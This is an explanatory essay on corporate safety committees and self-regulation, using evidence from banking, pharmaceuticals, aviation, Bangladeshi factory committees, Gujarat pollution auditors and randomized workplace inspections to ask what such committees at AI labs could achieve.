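# Corporate safety committees at AI labs: what banking, aviation and pharmaceuticals show about firms that regulate themselves

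## What a corporate safety committee is and what powers it can hold

A corporate safety committee is a standing group, inside a company or attached to it, that reviews the risks the company's products pose to other people. Banks call theirs risk committees, drug companies call them compliance committees, and airlines and aircraft makers call them safety boards. AI developers have begun to set up similar committees, and in September 2026 six US technology companies promised the White House that an independent committee of directors would oversee their controls. All of these are forms of self-regulation, in which a firm or an industry sets its own safety rules, checks whether it follows them and enforces them on itself.

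A company chooses the members of its safety committee, pays them, and largely controls what they can read. The people a failure would hurt, such as depositors, passengers or patients, usually have no say in these decisions. Whether the committee protects them depends a good deal on its position in the company, because that determines who can overrule it.

### Three forms of committee

A *board committee* consists of members of the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, note that US listed companies must have an audit committee under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and that financial firms often add a risk committee, which might review how much a bank stands to lose if its borrowers default. Delaware, where many large US firms have their legal home, lets a board give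 a committee nearly all of its own powers (Delaware Code, *§ 141. Board of directors*). The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters on which shareholders must vote. But a committee has only the powers that the board's resolution or the bylaws give it, so one company's risk committee may be able to block a product while another's only receives reports. Only directors can be members, so a company that wants outside scientists on a board committee has to make them directors first.

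A *management committee* consists of executives and staff who report to the chief executive. One example is Microsoft's Aether Committee, through which employees advise the company's leaders on AI ethics. Members of a management committee usually know the product better than any director does, and they may well delay a launch for weeks. But they all work for the chief executive, who can overrule them.

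An *advisory panel* is a group of outsiders who advise a firm but cannot bind it. In many drug trials, a data monitoring committee sees the results while the trial is running and can recommend that the sponsor stop it, but the sponsor decides. Real committees do not always fit one category. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, classes both the Aether Committee and Facebook's Oversight Board as ethics boards, although the Aether Committee is made up of employees and the Oversight Board is made up of outsiders whose rulings on individual posts Facebook has agreed to obey.

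### The three lines model, and how a warning gets lost in it

Large companies commonly divide the work of managing risk according to the *three lines model*. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, published a version in 2013 and the current one in 2020, which it updated in 2024. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and who take risks in doing so. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance, security or quality, who help and challenge the first line. The third line is internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and answer to the board.

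Suppose an engineer at an insulin pump company finds, two months before launch, that a new model delivers a double dose in rare conditions. She writes a report.

Her manager, who runs the project and whose bonus depends on the launch date, reads it first. Without hiding anything, he can order another round of tests or cut her four pages to a line about minor dosing anomalies. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes a similar problem at the Swiss bank UBS before the financial crisis. UBS built up positions in US mortgage securities while general reports diluted the information and top managers never saw the true exposure. Campos and colleagues argue more broadly that people at each level of management have reasons to pass on good news, and those at the top can end up with a small fraction of what they need to know.

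Even if the report reaches the second line, the pump maker's risk department, it will be read by staff who were not in the lab and rely on what the project team tells them. Schuett reports the criticism that second-line staff may not even notice that the first line chooses what they see. They also have to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. At the French bank Société Générale, back-office and risk-control staff repeatedly asked about irregularities in Jérôme Kerviel's trades. He gave false answers, nobody challenged them hard enough, and he kept his unauthorised positions going for more than a year. Arndorfer and Minto add that pay and seniority are still considerably higher on the risk-taking side, which makes it hard to staff the control side with people who could have caught him.

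If the risk staff agree with the engineer, the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for measuring and limiting the firm's risks, takes the matter to the management committee. Campos and colleagues want this officer to challenge decisions but not make them, to avoid a conflict of interest. The other executives can therefore reject the objection and ship the pump. According to the IIA, second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines.

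Internal audit can give the board information that does not pass through executives. Under the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan, and can meet the auditor without executives present. However, auditors choose what to examine from a periodic ranking of risks, so they will not look at the pump's dosing software before the launch if nobody rated it as dangerous. A good audit can also come too late. UBS's auditors reviewed the desk that traded the mortgage derivatives and found weak controls, but took months to finalise their report.

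The board committee comes last. Its outside directors work part-time and, as Schuett notes, depend heavily on the executives for information. The engineer's finding may reach them as one amber square on a "heat map" of forty risks. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees present to them. That is reasonable enough, since directors can't retest a pump themselves, but it means a great deal depends on whoever rated the finding amber.

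Arndorfer and Minto conclude that financial firms need a fourth line of defence, made up of external auditors and public supervisors, because banks that had adopted the first three still suffered scandals, heavy losses and near-bankruptcies. They acknowledge that poor communication among these outside parties could create new problems.

The model is widespread but has little evidence behind it. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed it (the survey excluded people who did not know the model). He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest he found was a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, which compared business units with and without an audit. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The sample is small, and managers'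 perceptions are a weak measure of danger to anyone else.

### Five properties that decide what a committee can do

*Stop authority* is the power to delay or forbid a release, trial, flight or trade without management's consent. A board can grant it to one of its committees. A management committee can stop something only if the chief executive does not overrule it. An advisory panel lacks stop authority by definition, although a company may find it awkward to ignore a panel that is free to publish its advice.

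*Independence* means that members have no pay, career, ownership or personal ties that reward them for agreeing with management. But under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. If a founder controls those votes, every director on the safety committee depends on the founder to keep their seat, even if they have no other ties to management.

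*Access to information* and *staff and budget* are easier to check. The best list of questions about them is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), first issued in 2017 to help criminal prosecutors judge whether a company had a working compliance programme. *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024) points out that companies can use the guidance to judge themselves in advance. Prosecutors ask whether compliance staff can reach all the relevant data in reasonable time, and whether senior managers sit in when those staff meet directors. They ask whether the company has tested its hotline by tracking a report from start to finish, as in the insulin pump exercise but with a real hotline. They also ask whether management has refused requests for resources and on what grounds, and whether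 the company has better technology for spotting market opportunities than for spotting risks. These questions are about lawbreaking rather than dangerous products, but they apply to a pump or an aircraft with little change.

An *outside supervisor* is a public authority that can inspect the firm and punish it. Such a supervisor makes a committee's objection riskier to ignore. A risk officer who can tell colleagues that inspectors will ask about a decision is more persuasive than one who can appeal only to prudence. Inspectors can also visit a healthy bank and act before anyone loses money, while prosecutors tend to act after the damage is done.

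Strength in one property does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a committee cannot use its veto on a fault it never hears about. Independence also conflicts with access to information. People who work alongside the product team every day learn the most, but Arndorfer and Minto observe that control staff in that position may over time adopt the risk-takers' views. Outsiders avoid that influence but have less information.

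### Success and window dressing

A safety committee succeeds if it changes how the firm behaves and other people are safer as a result. Changed decisions are the easiest evidence to check. Prosecutors using the Justice Department's guidance ask whether any deals "were stopped, modified, or further scrutinized" because of compliance concerns, and the same question fits product launches and flights. But changed decisions don't prove that people are safer, since a committee could hold up products all year over trivial faults. Finding hazards earlier, such as catching a double dose in the lab instead of in a hospital, is a closer measure of safety. Raw counts of known hazards are misleading, because they may rise when a committee works and people start to report hazards.

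A safety committee is meant to reduce harm, but reductions in harm are the hardest thing to measure. Campos and colleagues cite the US aviation standard of less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, which they convert to one in 114,155 years of flying by a single plane. An airline that kept a hundred aircraft in the air around the clock at ten times that risk would still expect only one catastrophic accident in about 114 years, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence of whether its safety committee worked.

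Window dressing is a body or policy that improves how a firm looks without changing what it does. The Justice Department calls this a "paper program". It can happen without anyone intending it. Campos and colleagues warn that risk management without regular independent checks can quickly become "purely performative", and a committee that began in earnest can become window dressing if it loses its staff or its access to data. Insiders can see some of the signs, such as the committee meeting after the decision has been made or its recommendations getting no written reply. A hollow committee may be worse than none, because everyone else becomes less vigilant. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya's similar complaint about the three lines of defense, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

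### The committee that never says no

If a safety committee has approved every proposal, outsiders can't tell from that record whether it has any influence. Its members may be ill-informed or unwilling to oppose the chief executive. But managers may also know what the members would refuse and never propose it, in which case the committee influences decisions without ever voting against one.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, observed boards more closely than most researchers can. They read the minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake, and coded 2,459 decisions and updates. Boards voted partly or wholly against the chief executive in 2.5% of cases. (The abstract gives 3.3%, which the text reports as the share of votes that were not unanimous.) On 99% of the issues, the board had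 only one option to consider. But the boards were more active than their votes suggest. In 63% of meetings, the board at least once departed from the chief executive's line, asked for more information, or took an initiative of its own.

Even minutes omit the conversations between directors and the chief executive before the meeting, which is where anticipation would occur. Public records omit more. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found at least two cases in which the board had plainly forced out a chief executive and no public source would have revealed it. The companies they studied are unusual in having directors appointed by government ministers, and the minutes cover general business more than safety. But they argue that the relationship between board and chief executive is probably similar elsewhere.

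Some signs could distinguish a committee that managers fear from a weak one. Managers who try to anticipate objections will sometimes guess wrong, so a strong committee ought to refuse something occasionally. Managers ought also to revise drafts after talking informally with a member, and to withdraw some proposals before the vote. The best evidence comes from cases where a committee gains or loses a veto. If managers then start proposing different things, the veto mattered even if nobody ever used it.

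### Kinds of evidence

Experiments that randomly assign people or firms to a rule or an inspection give the clearest evidence of cause and effect. Schuett says such trials aren't feasible for the way a company organises itself, so experiments test only parts of the oversight system. Statistical studies compare many firms with and without a committee, but cautious firms may both set up committees and take fewer risks anyway. Official inquiries into failures can often compel documents and trace how a warning moved through a firm. Because they start from disasters, they miss any committee that prevented one. Court records give similar detail about what directors knew and when, but only on the points the parties chose to dispute. Charters and published policies establish the powers a committee has on paper. The best evidence of whether its members can use those powers is what the firm did when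 they objected close to a launch date.

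## Why firms police themselves, and why a committee can be for show

A safety committee costs money and sometimes delays products, so a company needs a reason to have one. It may want to prevent accidents that it would have to pay for. It may also want to persuade courts, regulators and customers that it is careful, and a committee can help with that even if it prevents no accidents.

### What insiders can find that inspectors miss

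The main argument for self-regulation is that people inside a firm know its products better than any official does. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws much of its evidence from fieldwork that Braithwaite, a criminologist, did at drug companies. The headquarters of one American firm sent three inspectors to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, without warning, and they spent more than a week in the plant. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew about the visit in advance.

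Company inspectors can also do things that officials can't. One quality manager suspected that if a sample tested at 80% strength, his laboratory staff would assume a mistake and write down 100%. He slipped weak samples among the normal ones to see whether they would notice, which government inspectors had no legal authority to do. A medical director suspected a scientist of running ten trials of a drug and inventing the results of another ninety. The director could quietly check how many animals the scientist had taken from the store and how much of the drug he had used. An official asking the same questions might have given the scientist time to pour the unused drug down the sink.

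A company can change its own rules faster than a government can change the rules for a whole industry. Suppose researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer. Officials may spend years negotiating a limit that suits every type of firm, including those that say it would ruin them. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that if each firm had to write its own rules, most could start following stricter ones while the government was still negotiating with the rest.

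*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when a government should rely on what firms know. If officials can easily measure the harm, such as smoke from a chimney, they can set a limit and let firms decide how to meet it. If firms all use similar technology that rarely changes, officials can tell them what equipment to install. If neither is true, officials can require each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it. US food safety rules work this way. Inspectors can't see bacteria on a carcass, and laboratory results sometimes arrive after the meat has left the plant, so a meat plant has to identify the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, and record what it does when something exceeds the limit.

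Requiring a firm to study a problem is sometimes enough to get it to act. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less, but does not require them to carry out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

Firms also have reason to worry about each other's safety, because the public and regulators may blame a whole industry for one firm's accident. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. US regulators responded by looking for new ways to prevent chemical accidents, and a workplace safety rule adopted in 1992 came to cover more than 25,000 facilities, most of which had nothing to do with Union Carbide. But a shared reputation is a weak incentive. Each firm pays the full cost of its own precautions and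 gets only part of the benefit, so it is tempted to rely on the precautions of others. The next section covers how well the chemical industry's own safety programme overcame this problem.

A firm's rivals may know that its product is dangerous but have no industry body to tell. Two competitors of the drug company Richardson-Merrell tested its drug MER/29, found it dangerous and warned the company, which ignored them. Ayres and Braithwaite think an industry body that could receive such results might have averted the disaster that followed. Braithwaite, on a later web page also called *Responsive Regulation*, adds that leading firms can raise an industry's standards and then make the laggards catch up.

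### Making it costly to overrule a committee

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that firms may be better able than the government to regulate their conduct without being more willing to do so. A voluntary programme will stop violations that don't make the company money, and even some that are profitable in the short term, because managers want employees to take the rules seriously. But Ayres and Braithwaite expect that companies will commonly not act on recommendations that would cost them more than those short-term profits.

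Their remedy is *enforced self-regulation*. Each firm writes its own safety rules, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The firm's compliance group enforces the rules, officials audit the group, and breaking the approved rules is illegal. Parts of this already existed when they wrote. US coal mines, for example, could write their own roof-support plans. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for failing to follow an approved plan.

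The rule most relevant to safety committees is that the compliance director would have to tell the agency if managers rejected the group's advice, and would commit a crime by staying silent. As long as managers followed the advice, the company could keep the group's routine reports confidential. Ayres and Braithwaite included this protection because drug companies had reasonably objected to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that quality staff will write less frankly if they expect officials to read their reports. They predict that executives would usually give in to the compliance director to avoid a public fight. This was a proposal, though, and no existing scheme combined all its parts.

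A duty to act on bad news can also discourage a firm from looking for it. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm is considering a study that has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem that a regulator would make the firm spend $2 million fixing, the firm loses $100,000 on average by doing the study, even if it is free. A regulator who wants firms to fix the problems they find therefore has to make them look, and needs staff who can tell whether they looked properly.

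This is difficult in practice. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the planning rules at 44 of them, mostly because they had not fully analysed their hazards. But since the rules came in, salmonella in the meat it sampled had fallen by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Other things may have contributed, but incomplete plans may still have been better than none.

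### Why a company might want an ineffective committee

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt departments and programmes that have little to do with their daily work partly because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as things a responsible organisation has. The usual theory was that organisations create them to coordinate complicated activities. A hospital or company that has them finds it easier to attract money and support, and to defend itself against claims of negligence, whether or not they improve its work.

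These official structures sometimes get in the way of the work. Organisations can keep both by separating them, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Organisations that do this make their goals vague, let professionals work without close supervision, and turn inspections into ceremonies. Meyer and Rowan say that hospitals treat patients but try to ignore data on how many they cure. A decoupled safety committee might meet every quarter and hear a presentation on risk, while the product team works to a launch date that nobody on the committee can move. Everyone involved may be acting in good faith. They assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and a close inspection would imply that they weren't.

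Meyer and Rowan's argument is theoretical, and many of their examples are schools and hospitals. They expect decoupling where outsiders struggle to judge the results. A customer can inspect a car, but it is harder to tell whether a school has taught its students anything, and harder still to tell whether a company has prevented a rare disaster. This complicates Coglianese and Lazer's advice to rely on firms' own plans when officials can't measure the results. They acknowledge that officials in these situations may also struggle to say what good management is.

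The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied similar ideas to US civil rights law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so many set up anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures to show that they were complying. Edelman argued that courts came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance without looking closely enough at whether they reduced discrimination.

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues more broadly against rewarding companies for their compliance programmes. In many areas of US law, a company can reduce or escape liability by showing that its programme is "effective". But a company can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, and courts find it hard to tell the difference, especially after something has gone wrong. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore gain some protection without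 changing its behaviour. Honest firms may pay for programmes they don't need, because courts treat firms without them harshly. If managers gain personally from misconduct and bear few of the losses, a weak programme suits them even if it is bad for the company.

Krawiec says there is little evidence that compliance programmes reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't, though she accepts that most managers probably want to prevent it. She is writing about lawbreaking, and a product can be dangerous without being illegal, but the incentive is similar whenever a company can profit from a risk to other people. The Justice Department's later questions about blocked deals and tested hotlines partly address her criticism, because a company needs more than a written policy to answer them well.

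### How a committee for show can gain real power

The people who run a safety committee may take the job seriously even if the company set it up for appearances. Meyer and Rowan observe that people who publicly support an official structure also commit to making things work behind the scenes. Braithwaite found that compliance staff in drug companies generally won promotion and respect by finding and correcting problems. Their careers depended more on their own unit's goals than on the company's profits.

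Some American drug companies also made their quality directors hard to overrule. The director decided in writing whether each batch of a drug was good enough, and only the chief executive could reverse the decision, again in writing. A marketing manager with an impatient customer might want to pass a batch that was almost acceptable. The chief executive had less reason to do so, because one batch was a minor matter to the head of the company, and if it injured patients, everyone would know who had approved it.

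Ayres and Braithwaite add that chief executives are in some ways like politicians, who can't keep antagonising groups whose help they will need later. In the drug, coal and nursing home industries, Braithwaite saw many compliance groups frequently win arguments with executives who wanted to put profits first. He does not give a count, so it is hard to say how typical these groups were.

Outsiders can strengthen a committee too. Once a company has announced one, journalists and regulators can ask what the committee said about a particular product, and employees can complain if managers ignored it. Silbey and a co-author, who observed safety practices at several sites, found that people inside organisations saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their relationship with the regulator was. A safety officer who sees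 the regulator as an ally can go to it when managers won't listen.

Managers can still make life miserable for safety staff by refusing travel requests, moving them around or giving them bad offices. Giving up one batch of a drug is also much easier than delaying a product the whole company has worked on for two years.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company is about to release a new product, and there is a 1% chance that it will cause a disaster. The company could remove the risk by delaying the release, which would cost it $200 million. The disaster would do $100 billion of harm in total. The company would bear $5 billion of that through lawsuits, fines and lost sales, and other people would bear the remaining $95 billion. (These numbers are invented.)

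If the company releases the product, its expected loss is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. That is less than the $200 million cost of waiting, so a company that considers only its own money will release it. But the expected loss to society, including the company, is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. That is five times the cost of waiting, so the company should wait.

Waiting is in the company's own interest only if

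*p* × *L* > *D*

where *p* is the chance of disaster, *L* is the company's share of the harm and *D* is the cost of delay. If the chance stays at 1%, the company's share has to exceed $20 billion. If its share stays at $5 billion, the chance has to exceed 4%. To find out when waiting is best for society, replace the company's share with the total harm of $100 billion. The chance then has to exceed only 0.2%.

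| Chance of disaster | Best for the company | Best for society | What a committee can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Release | Release | Reassurance, or a needless delay |
| 0.2% to 4% | Release | Wait | A veto, if members weigh the total harm |
| Above 4% | Wait | Wait | Evidence that the chance is this high |

*Penalties.* A government could try to make the company pay more than $20 billion after a disaster, but a company can't pay more than it has. If it is worth $15 billion, even a fine that bankrupts it won't make waiting worthwhile for its owners. A much smaller fine is enough if the government punishes the company for taking the risk, before any disaster happens. Another $150 million of expected cost would make the company prefer to wait. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a company that overrules its safety committee, the fine needs to be just over $300 million. The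 reporting duty proposed by Ayres and Braithwaite would raise that chance, so the fine could be smaller.

*Information.* Suppose the 1% is the chance that the product has a disastrous flaw, and the committee has a test that catches 80% of flawed products but also gives a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. A warning raises the chance of a flaw to about 7.5%, and the company will wait out of self-interest. If the test gave false alarms for 30% of sound products, a warning would raise the chance to only 2.6%, and the company would still release. Even a selfish company should be willing to pay up to about $19 million for the better test. But if a written warning might help people sue the company, its managers may prefer not to run the test.

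*Stop authority.* When the chance of harm is between 0.2% and 4%, a committee can be right about the danger and still fail to persuade a company that cares only about its own losses. A committee with stop authority can delay the release anyway. At 1%, a $200 million delay prevents $1 billion of expected harm, leaving society $800 million better off. This works only if the members weigh harm to everyone, because members who weigh only the company's losses will approve the release, as management would. Directors in particular may feel that their duty is to shareholders. The section on court cases covers what the law requires of them.

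Stop authority can also make things worse. If people blame committee members for accidents but never for delays, the members may block a product with a 0.05% chance of disaster, even if the delay costs $200 million and prevents only $50 million of expected harm. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge a similar danger, that a compliance director with too much power could push a company beyond what the rules were meant to require.

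In practice, a delay may also hurt customers, particularly if the product is a medicine, or do little good if a competitor releases something equally dangerous. Usually nobody knows whether the chance of harm is 1% or 4%, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch can find reasons to prefer the lower number.

### What to expect from the evidence

If this reasoning is right, committees should change more decisions when an outsider can punish the company for ignoring them. For example, a bank's risk committee should have more influence when supervisors read its warnings and can act on them, and a voluntary industry code with no penalties should achieve less.

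Committees should also do better when they have their own information, such as tests they commission themselves or staff who can talk directly to engineers. This should help most with hazards that would seriously harm the company itself, because managers will want to act on what the committee finds. If a hazard mainly threatens other people, better information may only give the company a clearer record of a danger it decided to accept.

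A safety committee's power to veto a decision should make the most difference when delay is expensive and outsiders would suffer most of the harm. If the company would suffer most of the harm itself, an advisory panel with good evidence might do nearly as well.

Committees for show are probably most common where a company gets legal or public credit for having one and outsiders can't easily check the results. They are likely to have long charters but few examples of products they delayed or changed. However, if committees without outside backing, independent information or the authority to stop a product change decisions just as often as committees that have them, professional pride and reputation must influence companies more than assumed in the release example.

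## Experiments and measured effects of self-regulation programmes

No experiment has randomly assigned board-level safety committees to companies. The closest one strengthened committees of workers and managers in Bangladeshi clothing factories. Other experiments changed who hires pollution auditors in India and which American workplaces the government inspects. The evidence on industry-wide programmes, such as those of US chemical makers and nuclear operators, is weaker because firms weren't assigned to them at random.

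Random assignment matters because companies that choose to have a safety committee differ from those that don't. Suppose ten sawmills set up committees after several workers lose fingers, while ten safer sawmills see no need for one. A year later, the mills with committees may still have more injuries, even if the committees have prevented some. Because of this *selection bias*, comparing the two groups would make the committees look harmful. If a coin toss had decided which mills got a committee, dangerous mills would probably have ended up in both groups.

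### Safety committees in Bangladeshi clothing factories

In 2013 the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh killed 1,134 garment workers. The government responded by requiring every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter, and recommend improvements to the employer. Factory owners resisted the law, which they saw as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce it.

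A group of 29 clothing buyers, including Walmart, Target and Costco, agreed to enforce a labour law among their suppliers. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, used their programme to run an experiment in 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. She randomly chose 41 factories to enter the programme first, and the other 43 joined after the study ended.

Nearly all the factories already had a committee on paper, so the experiment tested the effect of making existing committees do their job. In 10% of factories the committee had never met, and only 15% of committees had ever assessed the factory's risks. In 10% of factories, possibly including some of the same ones, at least one worker representative said that management had offered bribes or tried to block the committee's work. One committee consisted entirely of managers. When the researchers returned to that factory,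 it gave them the names of workers whom managers had told to pose as members.

The buyers trained four members of each committee for two days, required the committee to write an action plan, and monitored it for six months. After each activity in the plan, the factory had two or three days to send proof, and the buyers followed up with calls and visits. A factory that kept failing could lose the business of all 29 buyers. The threat was credible because the group suspended 179 factories during its five and a half years.

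About five months after the first visit, 56% of the committees in the programme had assessed their factory's risks, compared with 15% of committees outside it. Safety also improved slightly on an index Boudreau built from a physical inspection, progress on building repairs, and what workers and managers knew about safety. Factories in the programme scored about 0.16 standard deviations higher, where a standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from each other. Most of the gain came from the inspection scores, because workers were more likely to have guards on their machines and to be wearing protective equipment.

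The committees did not speed up the repairs that the buyers had ordered after inspecting the buildings. Many of these repairs were expensive, and Boudreau thinks the committees may have needed more time to push for them. A quarter of the factories had also nearly finished their repairs before the experiment began. Still, the improvements the committees did achieve cost owners little, and there is no sign that they could get an owner to spend a lot.

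Injury counts, like counts of known hazards, can rise because people report more. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15%, while officially recorded injuries rose by about 25%, mostly because of minor injuries. Neither result is conclusive, and the two sets of records cover only 62 and 66 factories. But the pattern is what one would expect if workers were getting hurt less and reporting more. No worker died at any of the factories during the study, so it can't show whether committees prevent fatal accidents.

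The committees seem to have worked by passing on information. Those in the programme met 54% more often, and their minutes shifted from general phrases such as "fire safety" to specific ones such as "risk assessment". Across all the factories, workers did not report that the committee had gained more authority over safety policy or that managers had become more responsive to the committee. This fits the idea that a committee can help without the authority to stop work when the fixes are cheap and managers hadn't noticed the problem.

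The programme helped factories that were already well managed much more than badly managed ones. Boudreau judged management by how often managers met workers to discuss production. Compliance with the committee law improved by 0.36 standard deviations at the well-managed factories and by 0.08 at the badly managed ones. Safety also seemed to improve more at the well-managed factories, but the difference could be due to chance. At the badly managed factories, workers' job satisfaction and well-being fell in the first few months. Boudreau suggests that workers there may have learned from the failed committee that their employer was unwilling or unable to cooperate with them.

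Even close monitoring missed a good deal. At 13 of the 36 factories that had taken part by the second visit, the buyers' records wrongly showed that the committee had done a risk assessment. A couple of these factories had falsified the record, and at a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

Three or four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the committees still followed the law more closely than those in the comparison group. The safety advantage had shrunk to 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. Boudreau found no evidence that the committees had reduced wages, employment or productivity.

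It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the committees. Managers who know their biggest customers are watching may fix a machine guard whether or not a committee asks them to. The committee members also had a strong reason to care, because they were mostly discussing dangers to themselves and their colleagues. A company's directors have less reason to worry about strangers its products might hurt.

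Studies of workers on boards of directors concern a higher level of the company but provide less evidence about safety. Boudreau cites two studies, by Jäger and colleagues and by Harju and colleagues, of changes to European laws on board representation. Both found that worker representation had very limited effects on a wide range of outcomes for firms and workers.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

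The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, although the other rules look strict. The regulator has to recertify auditors every two years, an auditor can't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one who files false reports can lose their licence.

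Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in their study, cost about $800. Many auditors apparently made up at least some of the numbers.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The new system had four parts:

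1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. It could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit. The fee did not depend on what the auditor found.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned to measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these *back-checks* could happen but not when.
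4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the back-checks received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

Each part supports the others. If plants could still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work, even with occasional back-checks. An auditor could also take the higher fee and invent the numbers as before if nobody checked the readings.

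Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results were especially bad for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

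Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had changed the rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped. This evidence is weaker, though, because the bonuses began at all the plants in the new system at once.

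About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the other plants. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group contribute to this result, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had a history of violations.

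The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It issued a closure warning or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore a much more serious threat to the worst polluters than to plants slightly over the limit. Plants had a reason to act on the auditors' information because the regulator could punish them.

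Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they describe these numbers as far from definitive. They tested the changes only as a package, so they can't say how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. They also followed the plants for only two years, and over a longer period the engineers doing the back-checks might have started to collude with the auditors.

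Most safety committees have the same conflict of interest as auditors under the old system, and so do outside assessors hired by AI labs. To reduce this conflict, a company could let someone else appoint the committee's members and pay them from a fixed fund. Back-checks would be harder to copy. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can check that quickly whether a committee was right that a product had a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Smaller claims may be checkable, such as whether the company ran a particular test and reported the result correctly.

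### Random safety inspections

If regulators give firms a reason to act on bad news, inspections alone should make workplaces safer. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in high-injury industries in California, which the state had picked at random for inspection, with 409 similar workplaces that had not been inspected. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the study, injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection, and the cost of workers' injury claims fell by 26%. Sales, employment and the firms' chances of survival showed no detectable change.

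The word "randomized" in the title is slightly misleading. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) likened the analysis to that of a clinical trial. But the researchers did not have the list the state had drawn the names from, so they built their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. If they skipped certain kinds of firm, some of those firms could have ended up in the comparison group. The Department of Labor therefore classified the study as nonexperimental and rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate. It did find that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

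The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a proper lottery. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, summarises the results in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Between 2001 and 2010, the lottery included 13,251 workplaces, mostly with two to four times the average US injury rate. In the year of the inspection and the three years after it, workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not selected. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive" but not yet strong evidence.

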